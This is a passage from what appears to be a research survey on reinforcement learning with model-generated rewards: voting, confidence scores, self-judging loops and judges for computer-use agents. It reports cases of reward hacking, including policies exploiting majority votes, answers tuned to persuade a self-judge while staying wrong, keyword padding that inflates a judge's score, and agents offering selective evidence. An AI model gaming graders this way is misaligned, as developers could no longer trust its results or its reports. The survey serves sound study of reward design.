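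Voting and self-certainty lasted longest. Changing the number of attempts or the mini-batch size barely affected self-certainty, but the model also improved very little. He et al.'s results for self-certainty look more like a flat line than the rise and fall they attribute to all intrinsic rewards.

They also trained the model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log probability of the words. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's most likely answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. In the other three, the answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. This is the most direct evidence that intrinsic rewards mainly amplify what a model already prefers.

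The effect on other problems was less predictable. In a follow-up, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, where its most confident attempt was mostly wrong. The model began to solve two problems it had not trained on, but these were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment. It was evidently already close to solving them, so the result doesn't show that training on wrong answers helps in general.

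### Small sets of problems

The stability of training depended on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the policy learned to exploit the vote. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did.

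Their explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally, making it confident about those problems without changing how it approaches others. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the trained model's distance from the original was only 0.057, and on 512 problems it was about twice that.

Another explanation is that GRPO effectively stops training the model when the set is small. Over 600 steps, the model sees each of 32 problems 600 times and soon gives the same answer on every attempt, which makes all advantages zero. A set of thousands keeps supplying problems on which the attempts still disagree, so the model can keep learning the wrong habit. If this is the main reason, small sets are safe for rewards based on votes but not necessarily for confidence rewards, which are rarely equal across attempts.

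He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which the model's leading answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the vote was wrong on all 32, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose by a few points. As with the random and wrong rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, some of the benefit of training apparently doesn't depend on whether the rewards are right.

These results help explain the success of TTRL, which trains on the small set of questions it needs to answer. When He and colleagues trained their model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and then held steady, and it also improved on AIME 2024. MATH-500 is about as large as the smallest set on which training collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes through it, compared with about 38 in the run on 512 problems. A developer with a few dozen similar questions and no answers could reasonably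 try voting, but it looks much riskier for general training on thousands of tasks.

### What the time of collapse predicts

A model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness should train this way for longer before it collapses. It should also gain more from ordinary RLVR, because it already produces right answers often enough for a checker to reward them. He and colleagues therefore propose the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which the accuracy of rewards from the vote falls below 1%. This can happen only if nearly all attempts agree and nearly all are wrong.

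They measured it for seven models and compared it with each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass of training with correct answers:

| Model | Step of collapse | Gain from RLVR, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 |

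The models are in the same order in both columns, apart from one tie. The usual alternative, measuring how many more problems a model solves in 256 attempts than in one, ranked the models less accurately. With settings that speed up the collapse, the test also used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with correct answers.

The match is impressive, but it comes from seven models, five of them from one family, and a test of 30 questions. The measure also requires correct answers, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none. Reward accuracy is a comparison with those answers. Watching for when all attempts agree wouldn't be a safe replacement, because the stable runs on 32 problems reached agreement too.

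Model size alone does not reliably predict stability. In the table, the larger Qwen models lasted longer than the smaller ones of the same generation, but in another comparison Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Attempts to repair the vote

Several methods from 2026 keep the vote but try to limit the damage when it is wrong. *SelectTTRL* (2026) uses the model's internal representations to choose a subset of questions for training and leaves the reward unchanged. The extinction-window paper proposes tracking two measures for each question during training. The match rate is the share of attempts that give the leading answer, and the flip rate is how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. These measures show whether the leading answer has settled, but they can look the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

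Another option is to base the reward on the whole distribution of answers, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The paper criticises majority voting for discarding every attempt outside the majority, whatever its quality. Using the whole distribution helps if a good answer is a close second. As with the frequency-based reward that Tan and colleagues tested, though, the policy's own answers still determine the reward.

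Outside evidence does more to solve the problem. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tool checks the consensus answer and can correct a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates rewards for the model's confidence in whatever it wrote from rewards for the probability it gives to a known correct answer. The second kind needs a reference answer, but it ties confidence to correctness. According to the paper, the first kind generally can't beat rewards based on correctness and tends to lead to reward hacking or a loss of diversity.

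### Why agents are harder

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Voting would not work on research reports, because it counts identical answers and no two reports match word for word.

A program could group the reports by meaning instead. EMPO, a method described by He and colleagues, does this for answers and rewards each attempt with its group's share of all attempts. But two reports can agree on thirty facts and disagree on the recommendation, and deciding whether they belong in the same group is then a form of grading. The largest group might also contain the most conventional reports rather than the best ones.

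Voting on actions has a different problem because good actions can differ. Two agents can fix the same bug well by editing different files. Voting at each step is also hard, because once one agent has opened a file and another has run a search, they have different information, and the best next action for one may be pointless for the other.

Some agent tasks end in a state that a program can compare across attempts, such as a database. Voting is possible on these tasks, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. In ThinkingBox's hotel task, for instance, the untrained model skipped the manager's approval in most attempts. If those attempts left matching records, voting would have rewarded the violation and trained the model to commit it every time.

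Confidence rewards avoid the problem of comparing results, because the trainer can compute them for any text. But they measure how predictable the agent's words are, which is a poor guide to whether an action worked. For example, an agent might misread a booking number and cancel the wrong reservation. The cancellation command has a fixed format, so the policy will probably write it with near certainty whether or not the number is right. The database or the tool's response would show the mistake, but neither contributes to the score, because the policy did not write them. An agent trained this way might also learn the equivalent of padding, such as listing the same folder repeatedly, because routine commands are easy to predict.

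In 2025, Zuo and colleagues left agent tasks for future work, and later attempts have changed what the signal measures. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards changes in the model's beliefs after each interaction, whereas most earlier methods score confidence over a whole sequence. This suits an agent that has to gather information, because it can credit the particular question or search from which the agent learned something. Unlike plain confidence rewards, it also uses the environment's responses. But a convincing web page with false information would also change the agent's beliefs, so the reward's reliability depends on the quality of the evidence the agent finds.

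*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) makes agents' work comparable by having them write programs. Several agents each investigate one sample case by following a written procedure. From their records, the system generates several candidate tools and runs each one on all the sample cases. It can compare the tools' outputs on the same case even when their code is completely different, so it takes a majority vote. For each candidate that disagrees with the majority, the system reviews the cases where they differed, writes a short diagnosis and revises the tool. It then repeats the vote and picks the tool that matches the majority most often.

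Voting was the most important part of this process. Performance dropped by 8.6 percentage points with only one candidate tool instead of several. The system uses the votes to select and repair tools, not as rewards for training the model that writes them. It also relies on language-model checks to discard investigations that didn't follow the procedure and to review each candidate's code before it can pass unchanged.

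## Rewards from the model judging its own answers

A self-judge reads the attempt, unlike a vote or a confidence score, so it can also grade open-ended work such as a research report. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University built a complete training loop around a self-judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and researchers still compare later methods against it.

### The self-rewarding loop

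Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and a small amount of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They used 3,200 good answers to teach the model to follow instructions and 1,630 examples to teach it to grade. To make the grading examples, they took answers that people had ranked, had a model write assessments of them, and kept the assessments whose scores matched the human order. They called the resulting model M1. The loop then had five steps:

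1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the existing ones.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each answer three times out of 5, and the trainer averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. If all the scores are equal, the trainer discards the prompt.
5. The trainer applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one and limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

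The updated policy answers the next batch of prompts and grades its own answers. M1 produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, which produced 6,942 pairs for training M3. DPO uses only which answer in a pair scored higher, so a judge that scores every answer half a point too high produces the same pairs as an accurate one.

The grading prompt tells the policy to add up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth for expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The policy justifies the total in up to 100 words and ends with the score. This format mattered a great deal. Before its training in grading, the model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people did when it used the additive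 prompt, but only 26.6% when it had to choose one of five quality levels. (The second figure is below chance, presumably because tied scores count as misses.)

The table shows the three models' results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and how well their judgments of answers matched people's rankings. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 everyday prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

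| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answer pairs judged as people judged them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples. The 1,630 human-based examples had already raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, more than four times the gain from the two self-judged rounds. The win rates are hard to interpret because answers more than doubled in length, and language-model graders tend to favour long answers. Human graders also preferred the later models, but these graders were the researchers themselves, and the test had only 50 prompts.

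Mathematics and reasoning improved least. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score even fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues think the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve mathematical performance by having the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

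### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues stopped at M3 and expected the gains to stop eventually. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, attributes this limit to the judge. The original loop trains the policy to answer but never directly trains it to grade, so the answers can improve until the judge can no longer tell which is better.

The follow-up gives the model a third role, that of meta-judge. The model writes 11 judgments of each answer, and the trainer picks the answer whose scores vary most. The model then compares that answer's judgments in pairs and chooses the more accurate one in each pair. The best and worst judgments become a DPO pair that trains the model to grade. Only the first two of the four rounds included training on judgments.

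Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of 22.9% after a correction for answer length. To limit answer length during training, both used the shortest high-scoring answer as the winner and the longest low-scoring one as the loser.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

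In the fourth round, plain self-rewarding added less than a point, while the version with the meta-judge added four. On a harder set of prompts, self-rewarding fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in that round and the meta-judge version rose from 27.6% to 29.1%, but these differences are within the margin of error.

Training the judge on its own judgments pushed it towards full marks, because the meta-judge favoured judgments that gave higher scores. The meta-judge chose the higher-scoring judgment 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. When successive judges scored the same set of answers from the original model, the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With nearly every answer close to the maximum, the scores do little to show which answer is better. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved early on, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds.

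When the researchers replaced the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger outside reward model, the win rate after one round was lower (24.6% instead of 27.9%), perhaps because Starling gave higher scores to long answers.

### Comparing answers in pairs

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), short for self-examining reinforcement learning, replaces the five-point scale with comparisons between two answers, on the grounds that choosing the better of two is easier than giving consistent marks. It uses a version of GRPO to train the policy on both its answers and its judgments.

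For each prompt, the policy writes four answers, which make six pairs. It judges every pair four times, twice in each order, because language models often favour whichever answer comes first or second. That makes 24 judgments, and each answer takes part in 12 of them. An answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose the wins come out like this:

| Answer | Wins out of 12 | Reward | Advantage |
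|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.83 | +1.37 |
| B | 7 | 0.58 | +0.34 |
| C | 5 | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| D | 2 | 0.17 | −1.37 |

(The formula in *SERL* divides by all 24 judgments instead of 12, but this doesn't change the advantages.) The average reward is always 0.5 here, because every win is another answer's loss. Scores therefore can't drift towards full marks, but they also don't show whether the answers are getting better.

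The judge earns a reward of 1 for a judgment if the chosen answer ranks above the other in the overall table, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they are level. If 18 of the 24 judgments are consistent with the ranking and the other 6 contradict it, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each consistent judgment then gets an advantage of +0.58, and each inconsistent one gets −1.73.

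This amounts to a majority vote on verdicts, and the majority can be wrong. If the model favours the more elegant answers in 18 judgments and notices a factual error in those answers in six, the update makes the policy less likely to notice the error. During training, the average judge reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, the level at which about 80% of judgments agree with the ranking. This agreement measures only how consistent the judge is, although Ou and colleagues take it as a sign of reliable judging.

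SERL also needs a rule about length. A win counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and shorter winners get a slightly higher reward. Without this rule, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, compared with about 600 with it.

Training raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%. The win rate reached 54.5% when training left out the judge's reward, and 54.0% when it left out swapping the order of the answers. On 300 story prompts, the trained model beat the original 78 times, lost 9 times and tied 213 times. On news summaries, it won 120 times, lost 43 times and tied 137 times.

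Summaries have no proper checker, which makes them a useful test of SERL against other rewards. Ou and colleagues trained one model with a rule that measures word overlap with a human-written summary. SERL's summaries beat that model's on 295 of 300 articles and tied on the other five. The rule-trained model's summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's. SERL also beat a model trained on its own confidence on 231 articles. For open-ended work, a model's judgments of its own answers can be a much better reward than a crude rule or an intrinsic reward.

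It is less clear that SERL's particular design matters. In a simpler method, the policy compares pairs of its own answers and trains on them with DPO as it generates them. This method nearly tied with SERL on stories (28 wins, 31 losses and 241 ties), although it reached only 54.1% on AlpacaEval.

Ou and colleagues reran the two earlier methods on Qwen3-8B without the initial human data. On AlpacaEval, self-rewarding never rose above the original model's 52.4%, and the meta-judge version peaked at 54.7% in its first round and ended at 52.5%. On stories, self-rewarding continued to improve, with SERL's win rate against it falling from 73.5% after the first round to 55.2% after the third. So how soon self-rewarding levels off depends on the task, and possibly on the human examples it starts with.

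All of these results come from language-model graders, and for summaries the grader used the same four criteria as the judge in training: factuality, conciseness, objectivity and helpfulness. If both overlook a kind of mistake, the test cannot reveal it. In one published example, about a football match, the grader called SERL's summary accurate even though it mentions a need for summer transfers and the article says only that there is work to do in the summer.

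### When checking is easier than producing

A self-judge has only the policy's own knowledge, but it can still add information if checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. In Countdown, for example, the player must combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 171 from 4, 7 and 25 (25 × 7 − 4). With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, operations and brackets, but the judge can check a proposed solution by doing three calculations and confirming that each number appears once.

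He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems. The policy wrote a solution and then graded it as right or wrong, and that verdict was the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 separate problems than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the policy began to exploit its own grading, but it then recovered and settled above 0.5. The true reward, which a program computed for comparison, rose throughout.

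A reward accuracy just above 0.5 can be enough for training. Suppose 40% of attempts are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Only 56% of its verdicts are correct, but a right attempt is still more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one.

The result also depended on the model's ability to follow grading instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two grading prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

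He et al. classify this as an external reward because it relies on a calculation instead of the model's confidence. They argue that such verification stays reliable however sophisticated the answers become. That is true when a program does the arithmetic, but when the policy does it in words, training can change how it checks. The drop near step 200 shows that the policy can exploit even this kind of reward.

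Countdown is about as favourable to a self-judge as a task can be. The question and answer contain everything the judge needs, there is only one criterion, and each calculation is small. The self-judge did much worse than voting in the synthetic arithmetic experiments described earlier, where checking a product of two long numbers meant working it out again. Research reports are harder still to judge, because checking thirty claims may require opening thirty sources, and noticing an important omission requires knowing something the report does not contain. Countdown also has a perfect checker, so a developer would have no reason to use a self-judge for it outside an experiment.

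### Answers that persuade the judge

The main danger is that the policy learns to persuade the judge instead of solving the task. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The policy answered each question, graded its own answers without seeing the solution, and trained with DPO for two rounds. Zhou made it answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. A program then compared its answers to 1,319 test questions with the known solutions:

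| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the self-judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the self-judge accepted (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

When Zhou replaced the self-judge with the known answers and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's grading did not become more lenient. The self-judge's reward therefore caused the inflation.

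The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy follows from three quantities. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Before training, this gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. The gap can never exceed 1 − a, so it is at most 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time but can reach 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. A model judging its own answers can therefore overrate them most on hard tasks, where developers often have no other reward.

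Few developers would forbid a model to reason, so the 74-point gap after training is not a good forecast. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The problem also varies from run to run. Of five runs with Google's Gemma-3-12B, three showed clear inflation and two showed none.

But low accuracy occurs naturally on harder tasks. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. When Zhou used the self-judge to select the highest-rated of 16 programs instead of taking a single one, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

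Other models missed many of the same errors as the self-judge. After training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of the policy's wrong mathematics answers, up from 48%, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the question without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

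However, the policy's accuracy stayed about the same with that reward. The judge also had an unusual advantage, since it solved 93% of the questions while the policy, which could not reason before answering, solved about 20%. On the programming problems, where the smallest model's solutions were mostly wrong, making it write its own solution first increased the gap. The method also needs a final answer that software can match, so it does not directly apply to a report or a story.

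For explanations and other free text, a policy can get a high score from the judge by using the right words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise the agent's score. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. This raised the score without adding meaning or breaking any rule. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions, not its weights, but reinforcement learning would reward the same trick. The developers had tuned this judge until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

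### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality deserves. It is easy to overestimate, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a model gives its own answers with reference judgments of their quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

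Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that even this kind of correction still counts many ordinary judging errors as self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. Then they replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, the cause is poor judgment on that question rather than partiality to itself. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control.

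Results vary widely around the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% of its vote, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior ones less of its vote than it gave the substitutes. Larger models more often kept a clear bias, and asking the judge to reason before voting did not reliably reduce it.

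Two papers also found self-preference on medical questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in several model families, though not strongly in Llama models. There was comparatively little on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer follows instructions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names gives little protection. Neither paper used Roytburg and colleagues' control, so some of the measured bias may be uncertainty.

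Judge models can favour their own answers without recognising them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that they also favour answers from models that belong to the same family or behave similarly. It also reviews evidence that part of the cause is familiar wording, meaning text to which the judge assigns a high probability.

Self-preference in the strict sense, where a judge scores answers higher because they are its own, may matter less for training than these studies suggest. All the attempts in a group come from the same policy, so if the judge adds half a point to each, the group mean also rises by half a point and the advantages stay the same. A bias toward familiar wording does not cancel out, because some attempts are more typical of the policy than others. The judge would then reward the most typical attempts, much as a confidence reward does.

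### Frozen and updated judges

A developer can grade answers with a copy of the policy frozen at the start of training, or update the judge along with the policy. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout, but this gives the policy all of training to learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts. An updated judge may get better at assessing new kinds of answers, or it may become more lenient.

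*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, gives the usual argument for freezing the judge. A changing reward makes it harder to identify which behaviour earned it during training, and with a fixed judge, any improvement in the score must come from the policy. The project did not test an updated judge for comparison.

In experiments with separate reward models, updating them during training has worked better than freezing them. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to set difficult tasks and another to solve them, with a reward model scoring the answers. With a frozen reward model, the solver improved about as much for three rounds as it did with an updated one, then stopped improving. The final scores on open-ended tests were 20.8 with the updated reward model and 16.4 with the frozen one. On tests with checkable answers, they were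 54.4 and 52.7. Chu and colleagues think the solver had improved so much that the frozen reward model could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The updated reward model in *J-Zero* learned from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. Learning from its own scores instead would have reinforced its biases. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than an answer from the model that sets the tasks. In the other, an answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, an external judge, agreed with the first kind of label 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind only 21% of the time in the first round, but 70–80% later. Although the labels were far from perfect, they evidently gave the reward model something new to learn.

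*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, reports a similar advantage. On two tasks with real robot arms, refitting the reward model to the policy's latest attempts raised the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points more than keeping it fixed. In another project in the survey, on reasoning about driving, an agent revised a judge's rubric and asked human experts to settle disagreements, and the judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

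The evidence on self-judges is less direct. The judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* became slightly more accurate as the policy changed, while the scores given by the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* drifted towards the maximum. Wrong answers can also become more persuasive to a frozen judge. When Zhou had the original Qwen3-4B grade wrong answers from before and after training, it accepted 65% of the first set and 89% of the second. None of these experiments compared a policy trained against a frozen copy of itself with one trained against an updated copy, which would be the cleanest test.

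A developer who updates the judge can check whether it is becoming more lenient by having each new version score the same old answers and seeing whether the average rises. But the developer needs human labels or other evidence from outside the model to tell whether the judge still ranks those answers correctly.

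## Judging whether an agent finished its task without a checker

The judges in the previous section graded text they could read directly. When an agent moves a file, books a room or changes a phone's settings, the result is a change in the machine's state, and the agent's final message is only a report of it. Someone can write a program to check that state for a given task, as ThinkingBox's builders did for their databases. Without such a program, a model has to judge the agent's success from other evidence.

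The most obvious evidence is the record of the attempt, but it is long. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, puts an attempt at 50 to 200 steps, and most steps add a screenshot. Some judges read only the last few, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that they miss important earlier changes. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), these records are so hard to judge partly because the steps depend on one another. For example, clicking "Confirm" is right only if the agent chose the right date forty steps earlier.

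Screenshots also may not show the files, databases and settings that determine whether the agent succeeded. A document can look finished on the screen even though the agent never saved it. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to take two photos. Even a person could not reliably tell from the screenshots whether it had done so.

### Reading the record

The judges that take the least compute are given very little information. In DigiRL (2024), a vision-language model judges whether the agent succeeded from the task and the final screenshot. In ZeroGUI (2025), a separate model gets the screenshots from every step but none of the agent's own words. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this keeps the agent's false statements from misleading the judge. ZeroGUI also collects several verdicts and gives the reward only if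 all of them find that the agent succeeded.

Requiring a judge's repeated verdicts to be unanimous works very well if its errors are independent. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. A unanimous vote of three verdicts would accept 73% of the successes and only 0.1% of the failures. But if half of the accepted failures look like successes in every screenshot, perhaps because the agent did not save its work, the judge will make the same mistake each time. The unanimous vote would still accept about 5% of the failures, while rejecting the same 27% of successes.

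Another way to get more from the record is to use the judge's uncertainty. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash score attempts by other agents at command-line tasks. An ordinary judge reports its most likely score, and two attempts often tie (27% of the time on these tasks). Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each:

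score = Σ p(v) × v

Two attempts can both have 15 out of 20 as their most likely score but have average scores of 15.4 and 14.2. Using the averages helps in group-relative training, where tied attempts get the same advantage. With finer scores, the judge ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised the figure from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three criteria brought it to 78.3%. The gains are modest, given that guessing would be right half the time.

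### Sending the judge to look

If the screenshots don't show whether the agent succeeded, the judge can gather more evidence. In ProRe, which Dai and colleagues built, a general model first works out what should be true if the agent succeeded, then sends a second agent to check. For the photo task, the second agent opens the gallery and looks for new pictures. It summarises both the original attempt and its own findings as short claims, which the general model compares to reach a verdict.

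In one test, an agent had to move a note called shy_king_copy.md to another folder. It succeeded, but a judge that read only the record of the run marked the task as failed because the cluttered last screen showed a file called final_shy_king_copy.md. ProRe's second agent opened the destination folder and found the note. This took five steps, compared with eleven for the original task.

Inspecting the result of a task is usually easier than doing the task, though by less than one might expect. On a set of Android tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of the inspections, in an average of 6.2 steps, and 53.6% of the original tasks, in an average of 14.7. For the third of inspections that failed, the general model had to reach a verdict from whatever evidence it had. The whole procedure cost about $0.06 per task.

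In ProRe, V-Droid inspected the phone for evidence and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the policies in the main tests, but V-Droid was, so in some tests V-Droid gathered the evidence about its own work. Dai and colleagues used the verdicts to choose among repeated attempts and left reinforcement learning for later work.

Cui and colleagues did train a policy in this way. The judge in their system, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather, which is the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did, without the agent's plans. If that doesn't settle the question, it opens earlier screenshots, and if those don't either, it runs commands or operates the interface itself. The table shows how often the verdicts of VAGEN and other methods matched human judgments on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The last column gives the share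 of accepted attempts that had really succeeded.

| Method | Accuracy on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy on attempts by UI-TARS | Accepted UI-TARS attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL (final screenshot) | 73.8% | 79.8% | 68.4% |
| ZeroGUI (last 15 screenshots) | 83.7% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| ProRe (inspection) | 87.3% | 88.4% | 80.2% |
| VAGEN (record, then inspection) | 92.9% | 93.4% | 88.5% |

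Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge throughout, so in the first column of figures a model judged its own attempts, and in the others it judged a smaller model's. VAGEN was about equally accurate on both. Much of its advantage came from inspecting the machine. Without those tools, its agreement with the benchmark's test scripts on Claude's attempts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. (Agreement with the scripts is lower than agreement with people partly because the scripts reject some valid work.)

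Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's rewards and to 30.5% with ProRe's. Every judge they tried improved the policy, even one that saw only a single screenshot, and more accurate judges generally improved it more. They did not train with a checker's rewards for comparison, so it is unclear how much the remaining errors in judging reduced the improvement.

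A judge can also change what it is inspecting. If it clicks through an application, it may save a document that the agent left unsaved, and then correctly report that the document is saved. When Cui and colleagues repeated their inspections on a single machine, they let the judge read but not change anything relevant.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds strict rules about what counts as evidence. The judge looks around the machine, writes a list of requirements, and then checks each one. It can use the agent's statement that it finished to decide where to look, but it needs evidence such as a file or database entry to count a requirement as met. To rule that the agent failed, the judge needs evidence from at least two separate checks. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge returns no verdict.

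On OSWorld, this judge accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary judge and 25.9% for a checking program written by a model. It gave no verdict on 22% of attempts. Sun and colleagues counted those as rejections, so it accepted slightly fewer successful attempts than the other two did. In training, a developer could instead leave undecided attempts out of the group, as Paniego did when a checker crashed.

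The agent and the judge both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so this was self-judging with better evidence. The model's assumptions still influence where the judge looks and how it reads the task. But they don't change what a file contains, so a judge that opens the file can discover that the agent was wrong.

### Evidence collected by the agent

The agent made the changes, so it could also gather the proof that they worked. SmartSnap, a 2025 method from Shaofei Cai and colleagues, trains the policy to complete a task and to collect a few screenshots that demonstrate the result. A separate language model then judges that evidence. For example, an agent that changed a privacy setting might reopen the settings page and take a screenshot. The judge reads a few images instead of two hundred, and they should include the one that shows whether the task was done.

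However, the policy chooses what the judge sees. If the policy deleted the right customer record and another one by mistake, a picture of the first deletion is accurate but hides the error. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training rewards whatever evidence the judge accepts. Zhou's experiments showed that a policy can become much more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Cui and colleagues left SmartSnap out of their comparison because developers can't add it to an existing agent without training the policy to use it.

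*StateAct* (2026) describes nearly the opposite arrangement. When the agent says it has finished, a separate check starts with only the original instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping. The check can't edit the work. It must find the file or record that the task names, and it rejects evidence found only in an extra file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent has up to three rounds to fix it. StateAct runs the check while the agent is working, not as a training reward, but the same separation would suit a reward.

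### AgentEvolver's fallback judge

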